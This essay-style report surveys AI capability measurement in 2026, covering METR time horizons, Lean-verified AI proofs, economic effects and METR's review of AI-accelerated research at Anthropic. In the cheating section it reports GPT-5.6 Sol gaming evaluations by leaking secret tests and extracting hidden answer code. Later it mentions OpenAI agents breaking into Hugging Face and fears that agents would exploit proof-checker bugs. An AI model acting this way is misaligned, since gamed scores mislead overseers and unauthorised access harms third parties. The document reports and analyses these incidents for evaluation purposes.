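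METR first estimated that the best horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025, or roughly tripled each year. With the 228 tasks, the doubling time for models since 2023 was 131 days, or nearly sevenfold growth a year. The previous set of tasks had given 165 days for the same period. Both sets show faster growth in recent years, so much of the acceleration is real, but the choice of tasks also makes a noticeable difference.

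The intervals in the table widen as the models improve, and the last is very wide. To locate the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, METR needs enough tasks that the model fails. Only 31 of the 228 tasks took eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on five of those. By February, METR (2026) described the set as nearly saturated, meaning the best models passed almost all of its tasks. In May it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

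METR published its replacement on 20 November 2026. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) present the results for public models in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, focusing on skills that matter for AI research. They added much longer and more open-ended tasks. Citing the news site The Information, Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the best horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

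A horizon that doubles every 3.6 months grows about tenfold a year. If a working week is 40 hours, GPT-6 Astra's horizon is nearly 700 times that of the first GPT-4, which came out three and a half years earlier. People who follow the trend closely expected less. In January, for example, Cotra's median guess for the best horizon at the end of 2026 was 24 hours.

"A week" is a rough figure, though, because most of the human times in the new set are estimates. METR typically has about four people attempt each task, so timing a single 40-hour task would take about 160 hours of skilled work, and some of those people would fail.

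### How far the numbers could be off

METR's chart has a logarithmic scale, on which every tenfold increase looks the same. Nguyen and Fithian checked whether equal jumps on that scale represent equal gains in ability. They replaced METR's straight-line relation between the logarithm of the time a task takes humans and its difficulty for AI with a flexible curve learned from the results. They then tested both on tasks they had held back, and the curve predicted success better than the straight line on all twelve measures.

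The curve is nearly flat for tasks between 2 and 30 minutes, which are all about equally hard for AI. A model that can do three-minute tasks therefore needs relatively little improvement to do half-hour ones. Going from 3 to 30 minutes is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. The correction mostly affects models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, and for some of them the new estimate falls outside METR's confidence interval.

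Nguyen and Fithian criticize how people read the chart, but they explicitly do not challenge the exponential growth. They also calculated a score for each model's general ability at these tasks, without converting it into human time. After suitable rescaling, the scores were almost identical to METR's published horizons. So the chart seems to be a good measure of software ability even where its units are misleading.

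They are more worried about tasks beyond the old range, where difficulty may not keep rising steadily with the time a task takes humans. If week-long and month-long tasks were about equally hard for AI, a small improvement in the models could make the best horizon jump from a week to a month. If difficulty rose unusually fast, models could improve a lot while the horizon hardly moved. METR's November tasks extend into this range, so a doubling time based on them is harder to interpret than the earlier doubling times.

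The human times are another source of error. In a March note, METR (2026) estimated that correcting for noise in these times might cut the leading models' horizons by about 30%, but could not rule out any figure from 0% to 60%. Noise tends to flatten the fitted curve. If a model passes most of the tasks, a flatter curve falls to 50% at a longer task length, which makes the horizon look longer than it is.

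Some other corrections raise METR's estimates. Its averages of how long people take on a task leave out those who tried and failed, so a task that most people failed can look quicker than it was. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a reanalysis on the forum LessWrong, found that accounting for these failures raises horizons by 28–47%. It also found that a systematic error as large as the typical difference between one person and another would move horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. If that applied to GPT-6 Astra's horizon of one working week, the true figure could be anywhere from about two working days to more than eleven.

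The doubling time is much more secure, and changed by less than 10% in every version of the reanalysis. If all the human times are twice as long as they should be, every model's horizon doubles too, and the growth from one model to the next is unchanged. Only an error that varies with the length or difficulty of the task can distort the trend. ErnestScribbler points out that METR may have introduced such an error by giving the harder tasks to more skilled people, which nobody outside METR can check without more data.

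### Cheating and leaked answers

A score is only informative if the model solved the task as intended. In June, METR (2026) tried to measure OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and found that the result depended heavily on how METR treated attempts to cheat. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test or using a strategy the task forbids. Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same agent software. In one task, it hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the secret tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer.

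There is no neutral way to score such attempts. If METR counts them as successes, it gives credit for work the model didn't do, but counting them as failures may underrate a model that could have solved the task honestly. Breaking into the scoring program is also a skill of a kind, and a worrying one, but the task was meant to measure a different skill.

A model can also gain an unfair advantage without cheating. Developers may accidentally train it on test questions and answers that circulate online, and it can then recall a solution it would not have found. Scott Alexander had the same worry when he retested Marcus's prompts. METR keeps some of its tasks private, and for models with openly available weights it looks for a hosting company that won't store any data from the test. It also uses software and human reviewers to look for cheating in the agents' work. With all these steps, an evaluation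 usually takes at least a week or two.

### Tests of judgement

Nearly all the results so far come from tasks whose answers can be checked easily, but many important decisions aren't like that. If a scientist picks a new research direction, it may take years to find out whether the choice was good, and even then people may disagree.

Models will probably do worse on work that is hard to verify than on the usual tests, because developers can't easily use reinforcement learning to train them for it. Testers also need to score answers, so they mostly pick the kinds of tasks that developers have trained models on. Epoch AI found that progress sped up on several measures around when reasoning models appeared in 2024, but warned that progress on tasks that are harder to verify may not have sped up as much.

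METR's pre-release test of Claude Opus 5.5 in September included both sorts of task. One of the five was a restricted version of a competition to train a small language model as fast as possible, where the result can be timed (METR 2026). Another used a collection of conceptual arguments rated for quality, which can't be measured with a clock.

In the November update, METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, which is METR's own line of work, and had its researchers score the designs. The researchers found none useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review. In a separate task, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

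These failures are relevant to superintelligence because designing experiments and judging arguments are central to intellectual work. A system that is worse than people at them can't greatly exceed the best humans in virtually all domains. But the first result is weaker evidence than it seems, because "useful to METR" is a demanding standard and METR's researchers would probably turn down most ideas from outside experts too. The comparison would be more informative if they had graded proposals from people and models together, without knowing which was which.

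Models are also improving at designing evaluations. METR rated Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", while the models of a year earlier were "clearly below the bar". That is hard to reconcile with the finding that no design was useful, unless a design can clear the bar without being one METR would want to run. Two verbal grades are also not enough to calculate a doubling time. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on tasks like these to remain difficult to establish, partly because there are so few such tasks. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor welcomed the more creative tests and was not surprised that models fell short on open-ended work.

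Tests that score a model's judgement by its agreement with human experts have another limit, which will matter more as models improve. A model with better judgement than the experts would sometimes disagree with them and lose marks. So a test like this can show that a model is worse than people, or about as good, but not that it is much better. In mathematics, by contrast, a proof checker will accept a correct proof even if no human could have found it.

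### From test tasks to office work

Real jobs mix verifiable tasks with judgement, so giving models real work is one way to find out how much the difference between the two matters. Epoch AI did this with tasks from its own staff. Hong tested six models, including Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, the two top models on Epoch's index of general capabilities. None met the standard Epoch would expect of an employee.

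Two days before METR's update, OpenAI similarly reported that its models did worse on tasks its own employees gave them than on the easier, more verifiable tasks in METR's original set. METR had also seen signs of this. The agents it tested did worse on messier tasks, and their performance dropped substantially when METR judged the work as a whole instead of relying on automatic scoring, since code that passes every test can still be unacceptable to a colleague.

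In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer and investor Ramez Naam (2026) used models' scores on Epoch's index to estimate what their METR horizons would be at 80% reliability, and compared these estimates with horizons that OpenAI and Google had measured on their employees' work. The estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Faisal reports that the measured horizons were about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after an adjustment, and nine minutes at Google, so the matching estimates would be roughly nine hours and six hours.

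Part of this gap arises because METR times people who are new to a project, while an employee who knows the code may finish the same job in a fraction of the time. The internal tasks are therefore harder than their length suggests.

Another problem, which Naam's critics have raised, is that employees sometimes ask for things that can't be done, or describe them so badly that nobody could do them. If 15% of requests are like this, a model has to succeed at 94% of the possible tasks (0.80 ÷ 0.85) to succeed at 80% of all tasks. For the invented model with a horizon of 8 hours, that cuts the 80% horizon from two hours to about half an hour, with no change in its ability. Because such a small share of bad requests can cut the horizon fourfold, there is good reason to distrust comparisons at 80%.

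Naam's evidence about growth is harder to dismiss. OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than extrapolations of METR's chart suggest, and Faisal reports that the gap has roughly tripled since June. Employees' knowledge of their projects and a steady share of impossible requests cannot explain this, because each would reduce the internal horizon by a constant factor without changing its growth rate. As employees came to trust the models more, they may have started giving them harder tasks of the same length, which would hide some of the improvement, and four months is a short period. But if the difference in growth persists, the doubling time of 3.6 months applies to work that a program can check, and ability at ordinary work is growing considerably more slowly.

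## What present models have done outside tests

Since September 2026, AI systems have solved several of the most famous open problems in mathematics and deciphered letters that nobody had been able to read for centuries. In one way these results are better evidence than test scores, because no answer existed for a model to memorise. But nearly all of them come from fields where people can check an answer without knowing how to find it.

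### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859, is about how evenly the prime numbers are spread. Near a large number *x*, about one number in ln *x* is prime, where ln is the natural logarithm. Adding up these chances gives an estimate of the number of primes up to any limit *n*. Up to a trillion, the estimate is about 38,000 too high, out of 37.6 billion primes. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026), in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, gives an easy version of the hypothesis, in which the error never much exceeds √*n*. For a trillion, that is a million. In an equivalent version, all the zeros of the zeta function, which encodes the primes, lie on a single line, apart from some trivial ones.

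In August 2026, a research version of Claude failed to resolve the Riemann hypothesis, although Anthropic reported that the attempt had produced a different result. The problem was "no closer to being solved than it was a week ago", according to Scientific American's *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem*. By October, AI had proved that the zeros are at most 3/8 from the line. Mathematicians had previously known only that they are less than 1/2 away. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, published a complete proof he had found with Claude.

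Alpöge's argument derives from Sergei Stepanov's method for proving a similar statement in a simpler setting, curves over finite fields. To show that a curve has few points, you construct a polynomial that is zero several times at each of its *N* points, just as (*x* − 3)<sup>2</sup> is zero twice at *x* = 3. A polynomial of degree *D* has at most *D* zeros, counting repeats. If each point counts *m* times, then *mN* ≤ *D*, so there are at most *D*/*m* points. Increasing the number of repeats without raising the degree lowers this limit.

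Repeated zeros have to do with derivatives, and nobody knows how to differentiate a whole number, so the method had no obvious counterpart for the primes. Alpöge describes how he and Claude found one in a letter that Mowshowitz (2026) quotes in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*:

1. Alpöge had the two of them working on a combination of two quite different ideas from a simplified version of the problem.
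2. He guided the work to a situation in the full problem that resembled the simplified one.
3. This led them to look at chains of theta lifts, which turn one kind of highly symmetric function into another. Each lift would imitate one repeat of a zero.
4. Claude came up with the length of the chain, √*X* lifts for a sum over the primes up to *X*. For primes up to a million, that means a thousand lifts.
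5. From there, Alpöge writes, Claude "far outpaced me". The two of them also translated the argument into Lean, a programming language for proofs that a computer can check.

The person chose the direction and recognised a promising setting, and the model did most of the work after that. According to *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Maier, 2026), Alpöge admits that he has not yet mastered large parts of the argument. This account comes from one participant, who works for the company that sells Claude, but a mathematician has little reason to play down his own part in such a famous proof.

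Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude*, thinks current AI could not have solved it alone and that "a brilliant mathematician with brilliant instincts" drove the process. That fits the beginning of Alpöge's account much better than the end. Marcus also hadn't heard of any new techniques in the proof, but the chain of theta lifts seems to be one.

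### How mathematicians checked the proof

Alpöge published 17 million lines of uncommented Lean code, with no paper. Lean's kernel, a small core program, checks each step of a proof against fixed logical rules. If the kernel works properly, nobody needs to read the proof or trust the person or machine that wrote it.

*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), by the Lean and Mathlib communities (Mathlib is Lean's shared library of mathematics), certified the result within a day. Volunteers confirmed that Mathlib states the hypothesis correctly, that the code compiles, that it proves exactly this statement, and that the proof is valid. The third check matters because a program could prove something trivial and label it as a famous result. Two independent tools compared the statements, and they matched.

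A bug in the kernel could still let a false proof through. Breitner (2026) writes in *Riemann con leche* that AI models became very good at finding such bugs in 2026, and that some people worried an agent might exploit one instead of doing the mathematics. Breitner had just created a checker that was itself proven never to accept a false proof. It accepted this proof, as did several checkers that other people had written in different programming languages. Aaronson notes that no AI result with a Lean certificate has had to be retracted, while several without one have.

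None of this explains *why* the hypothesis is true. Alpöge first said that a written version of the proof ran to more than 250,000 pages, and Marcus cites that length as evidence that the proof is inelegant. *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) reports that Alpöge later called that number a joke and put the length at about 60,000 pages. Aaronson expects mathematicians to need years to work out the ideas for themselves.

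### Fluids, puzzles and Fermat

The Riemann hypothesis is one of the Millennium Prize Problems, for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million each. AI had already solved another, about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. OpenAI announced the proof on 8 September. It shows that a smooth flow in three dimensions can "blow up", meaning the equations produce infinite values after a finite time. Quanta Magazine reports that about 10,000 agents, directed by OpenAI's mathematicians, found the proof using a model that the public can't use, and that the proof passed a check in Lean. The agents took 88 hours, according to Semafor's *OpenAI agents find proof to $1 million Millennium Prize Problem* (2026). The programmer Simon Willison calculated that 300 billion tokens of output would cost $15 million at public prices for GPT-6 Astra, though OpenAI's real costs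 may have been quite different.

The strategy came from the mathematicians Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, who had realised that one might cause a blow-up by using the term for an outside force, which experts usually leave out of the equations. Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University spent about a year developing this approach with language models, according to Scientific American. Buckmaster alleged that OpenAI had learned of their progress and adopted their method. OpenAI acknowledged that it began work after hearing a rumour related to the pair, but said that neither its researchers nor its agents had seen their work. Scientific American found the two methods similar. In November, Alpöge and Buckmaster published a stronger result, a blow-up with no outside force.

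OpenAI also proved the Unique Games Conjecture, releasing the proof on 6 October with a Lean version. The conjecture concerns puzzles in which each rule links two unknowns, so that choosing a value for one fixes the other. It says that if the complexity classes P and NP differ, no fast method can reliably tell puzzles where nearly all the rules can hold at once from puzzles where hardly any can. The proof settles the limits of many practical algorithms. For example, the best fast method for dividing a network into two groups with as many links as possible between them guarantees about 88% of the maximum, and we now know that, under the same assumption, no fast method can guarantee more. In *The Mathocalypse* (October 2026), Aaronson quotes Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, as saying that the proof introduces a completely new construction, which is evidence against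 the idea that models only rearrange what people have written.

The amount of human help AI needs with mathematics varies a lot. OpenAI released 377 mathematical results in October, most of them from a single prompt, according to a Quanta report that Torres (2026) summarises in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*. In August, Claude translated the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into Lean in eleven days. People occasionally commented on priorities or offered encouragement, but Anthropic says they wrote no mathematics, and no Lean except the one-line statement of the goal. That theorem already had a human proof, which gave Claude a rough outline to follow. Marcus's claim that AI could not have managed without Alpöge is about one very hard problem and doesn't hold for AI mathematics in general.

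### Software, ciphers and economics

Machine-checked proofs are useful outside pure mathematics too. In October, Anthropic and its partner Theorem announced that Claude had written proofs of security properties for 123 open-source software libraries, in some cases after finding and patching bugs. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026) compares this with seL4, an operating system kernel whose verification took 20 person-years. The comparison overstates Claude's achievement somewhat, because the seL4 team proved that the whole kernel does what its specification requires. A typical new proof is narrower, such as one showing that certain test programs cannot crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size. But developers almost never had even these guarantees for ordinary libraries before, because the proofs took too much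 labour.

People using general-purpose models also solved dozens of historical ciphers in autumn 2026. The engineer Carter Church needed six hours with GPT-6 Astra to decode an 1809 letter to one of Napoleon's generals, as AFP reported in *‘Mixed feelings’: AI cracks centuries-old ciphers* (October 2026). Satoshi Tomokiyo, who keeps an online list of unsolved ciphers, said that AI had cracked most of them since mid-September. Such solutions are mostly easy to check, since a wrong key produces gibberish. If a cipher swaps each letter of an English text for another, about 28 letters are usually enough to leave only one sensible reading. More elaborate ciphers need longer texts.

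Research in economics is harder to check, but parts of it come close. Schwartz, Andrews and Shapiro (2026), in *An LLM Workflow That Reproduces, Improves, and Extends Published Economics Research*, had a language model rerun the calculations behind 4,452 published articles. It flagged discrepancies in 3,460 of the articles or their appendices, or 78%. A discrepancy can be as small as a rounding error, so this doesn't mean that most of economics is wrong. The model also made a calculation at least ten times faster in 496 articles without losing accuracy, and developed a new extension of the analysis in 923. Speed and accuracy are easy to measure. Whether an economist would find the extensions interesting is a matter of judgement, and there the evidence is thinner. (Schwartz worked on the project as a contractor for Anthropic.)

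### Where the models fall short in use

The same systems need a lot of help with work that no program can score, such as explaining a proof. Tao (2026), in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, ranks three AI-assisted results from November by how well people have digested them. Only a proof about a simpler set of fluid equations is properly readable. The new Navier–Stokes proof still needs work to be professionally written, and the Riemann proof exists only as code. Torres describes a paper by Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, who found that OpenAI's written Navier–Stokes argument does not correspond to the Lean proof. The theorem is safe because Lean checked the code, but the written version gives readers a different argument from the one Lean checked.

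Models also make poor judgements with great confidence. In November, Claude put the chance of a proof of the Riemann hypothesis within 40 days at 0.05% and called any estimate above 0.5% badly miscalibrated, in an exchange that Mowshowitz reproduces. It missed that someone asking about such a short period might know something. Human forecasters also did badly: the forecast on the site Metaculus was still 2035 a week before a proof was announced. But most of them would have changed their minds if a stranger had started asking about the next 40 days. Agents can also competently do things nobody asked for, as OpenAI's did when they broke into Hugging Face.

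In computer security, AI finds flaws much faster than people fix them. Anthropic keeps a public ledger of flaws that its models have found in other people's software. A critical review by the security firm VulnCheck counted 217 that the ledger marks as fixed and 4,866 more that Anthropic had reported to maintainers, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (November 2026). Only about 4% were fixed, though that isn't necessarily the models' fault. A maintainer, often a volunteer, has to confirm each flaw, find a repair that doesn't break anybody's program, and get users to install it. But an AI system that could do the whole job, including winning the maintainers' trust, would not leave such a backlog.

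Robots are further behind. *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Google DeepMind, November 2026) describes a proof of concept in which a humanoid robot picked and packed car parts on Mercedes-Benz production lines with 96% success. This is impressive for a humanoid, but one failure in 25 is a lot for a factory, and picking and packing known parts is among the simpler factory jobs. An AI could be superintelligent even if the robots it controlled were clumsy, but not if it was bad at planning physical work.

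### Whether a famous proof shows superintelligence

Some people had said in advance that a proof of the Riemann hypothesis would be a sign of dangerous AI. Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology once told a reporter that an AI able to prove it "is not one I'd want to meet", and that mathematicians' jobs would then be the least of our problems. Slashdot's *The New 'Riemann Hypothesis' Proof Has Been Confirmed in Mathlib/Lean Communities* (2026) quotes this remark and his reaction in November, when he called the proof "a human triumph, and a day for celebration". Yudkowsky, one of the people most worried about superintelligence, was less cheerful. He considers the hypothesis the one mathematical result that people had named as a warning sign for decades, and expects the methods behind the proof to work for "anything you can definitely test", including building better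 AI. He doesn't claim that this is superintelligence, but compares the news to a company's announcement that it has made a million tons of 15% enriched uranium, which is not weapons-grade but could soon lead to something that is.

He is right not to, because even a famous proof is evidence about only one domain. A person with that much talent could probably learn to do many other things well, but we can't assume the same of a machine with such uneven abilities.

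Checking also makes unreliable systems look better than they are. The Navier–Stokes effort used 10,000 agents for 88 hours, which is about a hundred years of continuous work for a single agent. Nearly all of that work could have been useless as long as one approach succeeded and Lean verified the result.

"What no human could" is also too strong, since the results show only that no human had done it before. Alessandro Masullo had been working on the Riemann hypothesis for more than a decade and had a 940-page draft, which a colleague posted on the day of Alpöge's announcement. Within about eight hours, readers using AI models had reported problems in the draft. Perhaps somebody would have repaired it, or found another proof in fifty years. AI was much faster, but that doesn't show that no human could have done it.

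Any sceptic who said that machines would never manage a great proof should also explain that mistake before naming something else they will never do. Marcus made a more sensible prediction, because it didn't rest on a single feat. In a 2022 open letter to Elon Musk, he listed five things that he expected AI to be unable to do in 2029, and said that he would accept three successes as AGI. One was turning arbitrary proofs from the mathematical literature into a form that a computer can check. Claude's work on Fermat's Last Theorem comes very close to this, three years early. Another was working as a competent cook in an unfamiliar kitchen. No robot can do that yet, so his prediction still stands.

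Marcus now compares the Riemann proof to Deep Blue's victory over Kasparov, an amazing use of brute force that "didn't generalize to all that much else". His best evidence is Mathlib, over two million lines of mathematics that people spent years writing in a form that Lean can check. Medicine and business have nothing like it. In 2024 he predicted that checkable methods would help mathematics more than other fields, and so far he has been right. The comparison fits Lean, a special-purpose tool, better than it fits Claude, because Deep Blue could only play chess, while language models also write software and read old ciphers. We don't know how well this skill carries over to problems that nobody can check, and we can't find out from more proofs.

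In *If math is more than proof*, Grant Sanderson (2026) reports a widespread feeling among mathematicians that proofs were always a stand-in for their real goal, human understanding. If so, AI is far ahead of people at proving theorems but behind them at making mathematics understandable. This could easily be an excuse, since few people complained about poorly explained proofs when humans wrote them. But there is an independent reason to take it seriously, which is that Alpöge couldn't produce a readable paper despite having every incentive to publish one and the best available AI to help him.

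### Whether an ordinary economy rules it out

A popular argument that superintelligence doesn't exist yet is that it would transform how everything is made and sold, but most people still go to the same sort of job as they did five years ago.

The usual reply is that people adopt new technology slowly, however good it is. Factories began to install electric motors in the 1880s, but the big gains in American productivity came in the 1920s, after owners had rebuilt their factories around the motors. In 1987 the economist Robert Solow remarked that you could see the computer age everywhere except in the productivity statistics, and American productivity growth did not pick up until the mid-1990s.

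Productivity statistics are also an imprecise measure of AI's effects. As a rough rule, a technology's gain to the whole economy is the share of work affected multiplied by the saving on that work. If AI cuts the cost of 5% of all work by 30%, the total gain is 1.5%, or half a percentage point a year over three years. American output per hour has grown by about 2% a year on average since the late 1940s, but growth in a single year often differs from that by more than a point, so an extra half point would be hard to notice. Employment is no better a guide, because people who lose work to a machine often find other work, and companies can stop hiring long before they dismiss anyone.

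Sales figures are more direct evidence, and they show businesses taking up AI very quickly, but from a tiny base. Anthropic's revenue was $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, about twelve times its revenue a year earlier, as Fortune reported in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (November 2026). The Next Web put OpenAI's at $10 billion in *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (November 2026). The American economy produces roughly $8 trillion in a quarter, so even if every customer were American, the two companies together would account for only about a third of 1% of it.

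The Riemann proof had little obvious effect on business. According to Marcus, it hardly moved Anthropic's share price in after-hours trading. He quotes Jeremy Kahn, who points out that solving the problem "doesn't help you negotiate a contract better". This is a fair warning to investors, but it isn't evidence about what AI can do in mathematics, because nobody expected the proof to raise profits so soon.

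Slow adoption explains why a very capable AI system might have little visible effect on economic statistics for years, but it is a weaker explanation for a superintelligence. Factory owners took decades to use electricity well because people had to work out how to reorganise factories, train workers and persuade banks. A system far better than the best humans at virtually all mental work would be far better at those tasks too. It would still have to wait for construction, regulators and a limited supply of chips, so a superintelligence finished last month might not show up in the figures yet, but one that had been on sale for two years probably would. Ordinary economic figures are therefore decent evidence that the models people have been using since 2024 are not superintelligent, but almost no evidence about what a laboratory finished this autumn.

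## Whether AI is speeding up AI research

Superintelligence could be near even if present models fall well short of it, because AI may help developers close the gap faster. If closing it would take ten years at the old pace of progress, it would take five at twice that pace, and about three if the pace kept doubling every year.

Developers already have their models write code, run experiments and analyse the results. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company is handing over more and more of this work, and that its engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025. Anthropic reserves the term "recursive self-improvement" for a system that designs and develops its own successor without people, and adds, "We are not there yet". AI could speed up research a great deal without reaching that point. It is harder to tell whether that speed-up would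 lead to further ones.

### METR's investigation of Anthropic

The best evidence that AI is speeding up AI research and development (R&D) is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on it for eleven weeks, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. Chan and Huamani's *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) reports that METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for such work, though AI companies give it free use of their models.

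METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. A figure closer to 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised METR. Brinsa reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) that most, but not all, of the METR team shared this conclusion.

The main evidence that METR could publish comes from AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. The index jointly estimates the difficulty of many benchmarks and the ability of many models, so it can place models tested on different benchmarks on a single scale. METR found that Anthropic's scores rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

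That interval leaves out much of the uncertainty. Brinsa explains that it allows for errors in each model's score but not for the choice of models. The result also depends on an assumption about how task difficulty is distributed. Other assumptions, most of which fit the data about equally well, give results from 1.1, which would mean almost no change, to 2.9. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the estimate also falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from other developers. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make the later rise look too steep, or that Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do.

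Anthropic's models may instead have improved in a single jump. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, grants that the public models alone are consistent with a jump when Anthropic introduced Mythos and the usual pace otherwise. But METR also had scores for unreleased models, which don't fit that pattern and which raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. A forum user, dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, replotted METR's chart and found that a jump followed by a pace 1.63 times the old one also fits quite well. The unreleased models therefore make a lasting acceleration more likely, though it could easily be smaller than a doubling.

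### The evidence that Anthropic redacted

Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. According to Bot Mutiny, the redactions included key intermediate measures, estimates of how fast algorithms were improving, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic told METR that it wanted to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could still publish its overall conclusions and describe in general terms what it had left out. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged that the redactions made the work harder to check.

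The reason is plausible, since competitors would want to know what speeds up research at Anthropic. But outsiders therefore have to trust METR's judgement on the points that matter most, "much more than would be ideal" in METR's words. Anthropic could also refuse individual requests for data, and METR did not try the unreleased models itself. Midway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between making models more capable and making them safer. One member of METR's team declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work.

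METR disclosed all of this, which is a good sign. It also admitted that it could lose access to companies in future if it criticises redactions, so it has an incentive to soften its criticism.

The investigation corrected a misleading impression left by a document Anthropic published in August, which said that AI had sped up the company's research significantly, but by less than a factor of two. Anthropic's central estimate in the private version was just below two, and METR calculated from the private figures that one of the leading indicators implied 1.97. The public wording was accurate, but "roughly two" would have told readers more. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the July models posed little risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

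### How much of the acceleration comes from AI

A faster pace can only be part of a feedback loop if AI is causing it. METR guessed that AI accounted for most of the acceleration by October 2026, perhaps about 80%, but said this estimate was substantially uncertain. It was confident that the cause was not faster growth in the computing power used to train models. But it thought factors other than AI had probably played a large part in late 2025, when the acceleration began. Anthropic staff disagreed about how much AI contributed. One researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to set up, and that they now try far more. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor.

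*Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) converts METR's two figures, a doubling of speed and 80% of that due to AI, into a 1.7-fold acceleration due to AI, and uses this in its forecasts. The figure follows if the causes multiply each other. AI then contributes a factor of 2<sup>0.8</sup>, or 1.74, and everything else contributes 2<sup>0.2</sup>, or 1.15, which multiply to 2. Taking 80% of the extra speed instead would give 1.8, so the method makes little difference. The inputs matter much more. If the overall acceleration were 1.3, AI's factor would be about 1.2, and if it were 3, AI's factor would be about 2.4.

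*nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a series of comments that began in 2024, proposes a different cause. OpenAI's models began to improve about twice as fast in 2024, around the time that reasoning models appeared. Nobody attributed that acceleration to AI agents, because agents were not good enough yet. Anthropic's models showed no such change in 2024, but their pace roughly doubled in late 2025. So Anthropic may have had the same one-off gain from large-scale reinforcement learning, about a year after OpenAI. The leading models overall are not improving four times as fast as they did before 2024, as they would be if AI had caused a second doubling on top of the first.

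This explanation fits both the timing and the lower figure of 1.4 for all developers, and METR itself doubts that AI was the main cause at first. METR's case that AI has since become the main cause rests largely on evidence that Anthropic redacted, so outsiders can't compare the two explanations properly. The next year of scores should help, because Anthropic's pace should rise further if ever better AI is driving it, but stay about the same if the cause was a one-off gain from a new training method.

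### How much faster researchers would have to work

If AI really has almost doubled Anthropic's pace, it must have sped up individual researchers by far more than that. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates how much more. (Cotra took no part in the assessment and has not seen the redacted material.) The argument goes like this:

1. Models improve because developers train them with more computing power and because they find better methods. Training compute has not been growing any faster, so better methods have to supply all of the extra speed. For overall progress to double, methods must improve roughly 2.5 to 3 times as fast as before. Cotra widens this to between 2 and 3, since the size of the acceleration and AI's share of it are uncertain.
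2. Finding better methods takes both researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. If the two are equally important, research effort is proportional to √(labour × computing power). With the same computing power, it takes four times the labour to double the effort and nine times the labour to triple it.
3. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas faster, so it takes more and more labour to keep up the new pace. Cotra therefore guesses that AI now speeds up researchers' labour about tenfold.

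The estimate is close to what Anthropic's staff reported. In informal Slack polls, they said on average that the company's most capable internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. But they voted with emoji reactions, and METR treated the result as very loose evidence. In May, METR (2026) had concluded that a similar survey in an earlier Anthropic document provided little evidence, partly because of its small sample and how it framed its questions.

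People are also bad at judging how much AI helps them. In an early 2025 experiment, METR found that experienced software developers took 19% longer to finish tasks when they could use AI, although they believed it had made them faster. In February 2026, METR (2026) thought that AI's effect on developers' speed had probably improved since then, but it could not say by how much, because it had cut participants' pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which affected who took part, and it could not reliably time people who ran several agents at once.

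The eightfold rise in code at Anthropic looks more objective. Kwa (2026), also at METR, calculates that, under several standard economic models, this rise implies that coding agents alone have more than doubled each researcher's effective output. Others at METR disagree. The calculation assumes that a line of code is as useful now as it was before 2025. If AI took twice as many lines to do the same job, eight times as much code would represent only four times as much work.

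### Google DeepMind's steady trend

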